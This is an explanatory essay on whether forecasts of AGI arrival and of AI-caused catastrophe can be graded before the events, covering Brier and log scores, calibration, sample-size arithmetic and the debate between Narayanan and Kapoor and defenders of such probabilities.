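# Can forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe be judged before the events?

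## What grading a forecast requires, and what is missing here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. People who study or build AI publish two kinds of forecast about it. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Most forecasters summarise theirs by its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. P(doom) is a person's or group's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Both forecasts are hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the milestone or catastrophe and, for P(doom), a date by which it would happen.

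One example is a timeline from June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). It draws on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Most of the experts expected AGI before 2100, and their median year, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050.

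In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability, or P(doom), at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses his estimate alongside the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that expert commentators speak vaguely and rarely answer for what they said. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's forecast has a measure and a deadline, but waiting is a problem because nobody will be left to grade the forecast if the event happens. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In response, Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like.

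### Three senses of "good"

Part of the difficulty is that "good" can mean three things. A forecast can be good because it came close to the truth, as when a forecaster gave an event a 90% chance and it happened, or predicted a milestone for 2040 and it arrived in 2041. A forecaster can be good because she is calibrated, meaning that over many forecasts, the events she gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. A forecast can also be good because its author reasoned well from the evidence available at the time, whatever happened next.

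A forecast can easily be accurate, calibrated or well reasoned without being all three. If a meteorologist gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and it rains, her forecast was far from the outcome. It may still belong to a calibrated set, since rain should follow one in ten such forecasts, and it may have been the best forecast anyone could have made from the charts. A man who said rain was certain because his knee ached came closer to the outcome but reasoned worse. Someone who looks up how often it rains in April and gives that figure every day of the month will probably be roughly calibrated without checking current conditions.

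*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) gives a similar list for weather forecasting: consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happened) and value (somebody made a better decision by using it). Closeness to the truth and calibration both belong under Murphy's "quality". Good reasoning is not a separate category, perhaps because meteorologists get an outcome every day and can judge their methods by the results, which AGI forecasters cannot do.

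People often judge reasoning by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. In the classic demonstration, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew about the 8% risk both times, so they learned nothing from the death about what the physician could have known. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the version with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the version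 with the bad outcome higher 9% of the time.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but the effect held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people. This time each participant saw only one version of a case, so nobody could stick to an earlier answer. The gap in ratings between lucky and unlucky versions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64.

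Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can matter when judging a decision. If a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of bad information or bad judgement, especially when the decision maker has a motive to hide what he knew. People can also learn about probabilities from the results of a series of similar cases, as they can learn the proportion of red cards in an unfamiliar pack by drawing from it. This requires a series of cases, which human extinction does not provide.

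### Two scoring rules

When outcomes are known, forecasters grade themselves with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

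If two people forecast the same event at 10% and 50%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.5² = 0.25. They gave probabilities of 90% and 50% to what happened, so their log scores are ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.5 = −0.693. The 10% forecaster scores better under both rules. The table adds two smaller forecasts and the case where the event does happen.

| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event does not happen | Log, event happens |
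|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.908 |

When an unlikely event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 1% almost as much as a forecast of 0.1%, while the log score penalizes the 0.1% forecast considerably more. The choice of rule therefore matters for catastrophes, where much of the disagreement is about how small the probability is.

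Scoring conventions also vary. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add up the squared errors on every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". This doubles the scores on a yes-or-no question, so the 0.01 and 0.25 above become 0.02 and 0.50. Other writers flip the sign of the log score so that smaller is better. Anyone comparing scores from two publications has to check which conventions each one uses.

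Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score by stating the probability she actually believes. A little algebra shows why for the Brier score. If she believes that the probability is p and says f, the score she expects is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster says what she believes. The second term reflects uncertainty about the event, so it remains whatever she says, and it is largest for events with a probability near 50%. A low Brier score can therefore come from skill or from easy questions. A single score is also not enough to tell whether the forecaster's belief was accurate. If the event in the worked case really had a 50% chance, the person who said 10% was wrong and got a good score by luck.

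### Calibration and discrimination

With many resolved forecasts, a grader can split the average Brier score into parts. Merkle and Hartman describe calibration as stated probabilities matching long-run frequencies, and discrimination as consistently giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. The grader sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that all the forecasts near 70% go together, and computes

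Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's fraction and b, the fraction of all events that happened. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

A forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse overall score. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI models forecast 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, of which about 29% resolved "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018. But GPT-5 discriminated better, at 0.076 against 0.067, and had the better Brier score, 0.149 against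 0.155. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular question but answered 29% to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated, with no discrimination and a Brier score of about 0.207.

Calibration is also a property that no single forecast can have. One event has a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so only a forecast of certainty could match it. If somebody calls a P(doom) of 10% "well calibrated", they can only be referring to the person's other forecasts, and those have to belong together in some sense. The standard decomposition suits repeated questions of one type, such as daily rain. Merkle and Hartman had to extend it for a tournament that mixed elections, epidemics and stock prices, because the overall frequency of "answer A" in such a mixture depends on which answer the question writer listed first.

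### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that a forecaster has said "70%" many times, and a critic suspects that the events in question really happen 60% of the time. The frequency that the critic observes over n questions scatters around the true one with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 questions and p = 0.7, that is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap in dispute. The critic wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a good forecaster and an 80% chance of catching a bad one (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, as statisticians put it). The usual approximation then gives

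n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 136

Suppose a critic assumes that events forecast at 70% actually happen 60% of the time. Showing that the rate is 70% instead would take 142 questions, all forecast at 70%. A forecaster who spread her forecasts evenly over ten probability levels would need about 1,400 questions to get that many at the 70% level.

Comparing two forecasters on their total scores takes fewer questions, but still many. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. Even 100 may be too few. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse (2023) simulated an ideal forecaster, who always states the true probability, against rivals whose forecasts contained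 random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the noisiest rival beat the ideal forecaster about 8% of the time, and a rival half as noisy won about 24% of the time.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If one underlying fact settles many of them, the effective number of questions is smaller. This seems especially likely for questions about AI, since a single surprise in the pace of progress would shift many answers in the same direction.

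### What survival would settle

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, roughly eight times as high. Suppose everyone waits until 2100 to grade these forecasts, and humanity is still here.

The tool for weighing this is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation was on one view, divided by how probable it was on the other. Somebody who said 0.38% gave survival a probability of 0.9962, and somebody who said 3% gave it 0.97. The ratio is

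0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

So survival favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.03. An observer who began by thinking the two views equally credible would now give the lower one a probability of about 50.7%. To reach a factor of 20, which many people would accept as fairly strong evidence, she would need around 112 independent questions of this kind, all ending in survival.

Bolder forecasts are easier to grade. Ten years of survival would favor a forecaster who said 1% over Hubinger's figure, taken at exactly 10%, by a factor of 1.1. It would favor the same forecaster over one who said 90% by a factor of 9.9. Survival can therefore count heavily against forecasts of near-certain doom, but it does very little to distinguish between forecasts ranging from a fraction of a percent to 10%. Differences within that range matter a good deal when deciding what to do about a tail risk, an event with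 a small probability and enormous consequences.

Extinction would be more informative, favouring the 3% estimate over the 0.38% one by a factor of nearly eight. But forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% gets the best score. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore do best to say 0% whatever she believed, so the scoring rule is no longer proper in practice. The problem is less complete for catastrophes that leave survivors. P(doom) usually covers some of these, and a permanently disempowered humanity might still be able to score forecasts.

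### Timelines are different

A forecast of when AGI will arrive has no such defect. If the milestone is well defined, people will one day know whether AI had reached it by a given date, and the answer can strongly favour one forecaster over another. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A doubter might say 5%. If such AI arrives in time, the evidence will favour the group's midpoint of 50% over the doubter's forecast by a factor of 10, and if it does not, the evidence will favour the doubter by a factor of 1.9. Both factors are well above 1.03, and the result should be known by the start of 2028.

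Grading a forecast, however, depends on how its terms are defined. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, who grades his own forecasts each year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Whoever grades it will have to choose its meaning after seeing what happened. LEAP wrote its definition beforehand and also fixed who decides. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so the test is one of opinion, but graders will at least have a rule to apply. Even carefully drafted questions sometimes cannot be graded. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues report that Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, has had to annul about 8% of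 its questions.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is hard to observe. The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. No company has to make that choice or announce it. The forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so it could not be graded if someone did.

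Evidence can bear on a timeline before its date arrives, as it has with this one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If the 1.7-fold figure is treated as the outcome, that forecast gets a log score below −3.2, which is poor. The group said openly that the acceleration was unexpected under its model.

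It is unclear whether this surprise counts as an outcome. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up had a range of 1.3 to 3, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large the surprise was or how well it supports the new, earlier date. Baron and Hershey thought it fair to rely on results in this situation, where the judge does not know what the forecaster's sources knew, but the 2027 forecast has no results yet.

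### What people use instead of an outcome

For P(doom), and for timelines until they resolve, the evidence has to come from something other than outcomes. Some critics ask whether a probability can count as a forecast at all without a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Others check whether probabilities contradict one another or change in ways new evidence cannot justify, which can be done before the event. Forecasters' track records on nearer questions are another source of evidence. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones.

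Researchers have also scored forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts, and have reworded survey questions to see how much the answers change. Modellers examine the calculations behind published forecast dates in detail. Opposing camps try to agree in advance on which nearer-term events would change their minds, and a few people place bets or infer probabilities from market prices.

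## The argument that these probabilities cannot be graded at all

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on anyone's P(doom). Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They did not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they thought companies and other private decision makers might find them helpful. But governments can restrict people's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government that does so should be able to justify it to the people affected. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would disadvantage everyone who benefits from open models, and those people could fairly ask how the probability used to justify the restriction was obtained.

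An official told there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify such a probability in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI catastrophe.

### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class, but it has to decide which drivers count as similar. A 30-year-old who drives a sports car in a quiet village belongs to the classes of 30-year-olds, sports-car drivers and villagers, and each class has its own accident rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change a car insurer's estimate by about 20%, which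 the insurer can tolerate.

The choice of reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Tetlock still found several classes for the event, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of reasoning can be useful in geopolitics. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

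The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that a forecaster needs a reference class even if she is only stating how strongly she believes something. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay attacking P(doom), applies his argument to AI. Before the forecaster can settle on a number, she has to decide what kind of event extinction by AI would be. It could be a new technology going wrong or a catastrophe befalling a species, and each description suggests a different probability. She can give some weight to both, but then she has to justify the weights.

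Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when someone estimates many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. These methods therefore would not solve it for AI catastrophe, which is a single case.

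Even a large reference class may be of little use for the worst outcomes. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied a lot within the 50 years.

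### Theory and judgement

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions about physics to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This gives a probability for the impact, but titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

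AI catastrophe depends on technological progress and governance, and neither has an accepted model. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming it will need as much as the human brain, then estimating how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps much less reliable than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if both steps were sound, they would only help predict when AGI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

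Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of the superforecaster at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation and included no quantitative models. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

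titotal suggests several explanations for the spread. One is that the question has no natural bounds. Somebody who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it cannot be 20 billion, because the largest countries have only a billion or so. Nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being wrong by a factor of a million. Many forecasters also multiply a chain of uncertain probabilities, and the errors multiply too.

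Another explanation is misplaced humility. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Knowing little about a subject does not justify giving every event in it a probability of at least a few percent.

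### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain her reasoning because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record cannot justify that trust when the forecast is about AI catastrophe. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, her record would not make the landing more credible. Forecasts of AI catastrophe would also take decades to check. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, avoids the wait, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it helps with the reference class problem or tail risks.

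Narayanan and Kapoor make a mathematical argument about tail risks. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. A may still be exaggerating the probability of rare events ten-thousandfold, since her good scores could come from ordinary questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, no scoring rule penalizes this kind of error enough for anyone to notice.

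Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with a thought experiment about two other forecasters, F and G. Each answers a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows the true probabilities and reports them. G does the same, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that, so F is the better forecaster by construction. The two authors calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks.

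The numbers are this large because F and G answer different questions. To see why, write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage in log score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

For p between 0 and ε, this averages about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of the questions are in that range, and G reports the truth on the rest, so F's average advantage over the whole set is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

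Luck matters far more. The log score of someone who reports true probabilities has a variance of 1/4 on questions like these, and when F and G answer different questions, their luck is independent. For a 95% chance of winning, F's advantage has to equal 1.645 standard deviations of the difference between the two average scores:

ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(2 × ¼ / N), so N ≈ 2.2 billion

The same method gives 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score is lower because they left out constants, but such a contest is hopeless with either figure.

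Now suppose that F and G answer the same questions. They give identical answers to 99% of them, so on those questions their luck cancels exactly. The difference between their log scores has a variance of only about ε²/4 per question, and

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, which gives 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

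A grader can throw out the questions on which F and G agree, which reduces the number required by another factor of 100. She does not need to know the true probabilities to do this, because the remaining questions are the ones where G said exactly 1%.

| Contest between F and G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
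| Different questions, with the constants included | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, only where G says 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low. Only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, and the normal approximation behind the formula is poor with so few. A more careful calculation for the log score gives about 1,400 questions for the last row and 140,000 for the row above.

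G's exaggeration is also mild. Half of the events that he inflates have a true probability between 0.5% and 1%, so he overstates them by less than a factor of two. A's supposed error is much larger and much easier to catch. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the probability of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. If the true probability of each event were one in a million, it would be almost 100%. The 300 quiet events would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of about 20, and the grader would not even need a rival forecaster for comparison.

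As a rule of thumb, if a forecaster gives each of about 3/p unrelated events a probability of p and none of them happens, that casts this much doubt on the forecasts. For forecasts of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 events, so exaggeration among very small probabilities still can't be detected in practice. But the published figures for AI catastrophe that worry Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly between a fraction of a percent and 25%, where a few hundred events would often be enough.

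Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, found a similar bias in more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. The results show that a tendency towards false positives can be measured given enough questions, though not all of the assessments were forecasts of rare events.

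Only the reference class problem remains of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If A's 300 events are floods, assassinations and bank failures, a grader can learn from them whether A exaggerates the probability of such events, but not whether AI catastrophe is an event of that kind. A may have reached her 1% for a flood by looking up past floods and her 1% for AI catastrophe by following an argument about superintelligence. In that case, her success with floods is little evidence of whether the argument is sound.

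### Defences of probabilities for unique events

Many critics of P(doom) say that a unique event has no probability at all. Scott Alexander replies to this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts by arguing that percentages express likelihood more precisely than words. If engineers study a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 and report that it is "very unlikely", a listener will want to know whether that means 5% or something close to impossible. A space agency might also act differently at 5% than at 25%.

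He then describes three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but nobody knows which way. The third is some process, possibly not a coin flip, with two groups of outcomes, and somebody has arbitrarily called one group "heads". The right probability of heads is 50% for all three, although the listener knows a great deal about the first coin and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and does not have to describe how much anyone knows, which people can ask about separately.

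Alexander's main argument is that these numbers are useful in practice. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. An oil trader who used the team's estimates would do better over time than one who used random numbers or added five points to every estimate. If critics refuse to call such an estimate a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability", provided that they treat it exactly as they would a probability.

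*Not Even Wrong* objects that the oil trader is relying on the forecasters' calibration over hundreds of questions, which is no guide to a forecast about an unprecedented event. It also replies to defenders of the shmrobability that if P(doom) is a rough heuristic, people should stop using it to calculate the expected value of policies, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. Samotsvety's 17% is indeed useful because the team is well calibrated. But some values of P(doom) are more open to criticism than others, since survival would count heavily against a forecast of 90%. *Not Even Wrong* suggests otherwise when it asks what outcome could show that 30% was wrong.

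Alexander also argues that a person who knew nothing about AI should put the chance of it destroying the world at 50%, and that anyone who finds this too high must know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The 50% starting point is debatable, because someone who knew nothing could instead divide the future into AI destroying the world, improving it or leaving it much the same, and give each outcome a 33% chance. The number depends on how the forecaster describes the possibilities, which is the reference class problem again.

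An employee of Metaculus made a similar defence in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, based partly on how forecasts track change. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows how a probability can summarise conflicting news about a unique event, although wars have many more precedents than AI catastrophe.

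The same reply gives an example of how numbers can clarify a disagreement. One person puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would only move to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it make the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The mistake supports the case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if she had said only that the risk was "negligible".

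Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events. They object on empirical grounds that these particular forecasts lack justification, which could change. They also support forecasting AI milestones, where a good record on earlier milestones would be relevant evidence, but they warn that milestones can be badly chosen. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

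### Low numbers and the burden of proof

If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, a very low estimate is as doubtful as a high one. A reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also do good if the risk were high.

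Most of the biases Narayanan and Kapoor discuss push estimates upwards. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their time among others who think the same. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Averaging their answers would not remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters have an incentive to choose the high end of their range, because the log score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives a 0% probability to something that happens.

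The point about incentives is weaker than it looks. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected log score by reporting the mean of her range. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her mean is about 1%, which is much higher than the figure she considers most likely. She is not exaggerating if she reports it, because 1% is the probability that follows from her beliefs for an event that can happen only once.

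Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases might push estimates down. They find the arguments for these biases less persuasive, but their main reason for setting them aside is the burden of proof. They place it on people who cite high estimates to justify limiting others' freedom through restrictions on AI. A low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if someone used it to justify such limits.

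This is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to argue first, and it will appeal to people who value liberty most. But it does not show that the risk is low, and it assumes that only restrictions impose something on people without their consent. Those who fear AI catastrophe would say that unrestricted development does this too, by exposing everybody to a danger that few chose. Anyone who accepts this will want both sides to justify their estimates, which neither can do on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account.

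### Probability and confidence

Alexander advised, about the three coins, asking separately how much the forecaster knows. Intelligence agencies have long tried to do this by attaching "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to their judgements. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that these labels are vague because they combine the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information, meaning how far the analyst expects further study to change her estimate.

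Two decisions by American presidents illustrate the difference. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told George W. Bush that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Analysts were virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need, so Hayden gave the judgement "low confidence". Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and his officials could keep gathering information.

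In 2010, intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA team searching for him put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Obama asked for more information, but by the spring of 2011 officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and the people in the compound could leave at any time. Obama ordered a raid, although his analysts were less certain and less united than Bush's had been.

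Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials treat the three kinds of confidence separately. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College short descriptions of proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the probability in each description by 15 percentage points, along with the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. Each change affected how the officials judged the proposals. The prospect of learning more had at least twice as much effect on their willingness to wait as on any of their other judgements. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways, giving the same rating for all three only 17% of the time.

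The officials were responding to the amount of evidence behind a probability, which standard decision theory ignores. A person who maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and treats a 10% chance based on thousands of cases the same as a 10% chance based on a hunch. Many people prefer the first kind, and most decision theorists think this preference is mistaken. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that evidence matters for ethical and political reasons, as it does in a criminal court, where jurors should not convict someone only because guilt seems likely.

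Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work to support their case, arguing that AI risk forecasts do badly on evidence and on the range of opinion. They leave out responsiveness, which complicates their argument. They believe that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI catastrophe. If they are right, governments will learn very little by waiting and have the same reason to decide now that Obama had in 2011. If useful evidence is coming, governments have more reason to wait, but also more reason to expect forecasts to improve.

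### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University wants experts to report a number for what they do not know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of a star as 1/3 from the faces you have seen, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, because any of the other three faces could have one.

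Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. The terms come from a branch of mathematics known as evidence theory or Dempster-Shafer theory. For AI, he would have experts divide their certainty between catastrophe (C), no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), with the three adding up to 1. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

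Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. In one study, a group of forecasters worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%. They might have meant [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the three numbers are the support for catastrophe, the support against it, and ignorance. Someone with this view has no ignorance and thinks the evidence is three to one against catastrophe, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. The forecasters might also have meant [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Someone with this view has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. They would still answer "25%" if asked for their P(doom), because the little evidence they have is also three to one against catastrophe.

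Lohn suggests that some disagreements about AI may be of this kind. Sceptics in the same study gave a probability of 0.1%, 250 times lower than the worried group's. If the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both would have the same Belief in catastrophe (0.0005) and would disagree only about the strength of the case against it (0.4995 versus 0.0015). This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for these figures. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two separate questions, on how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

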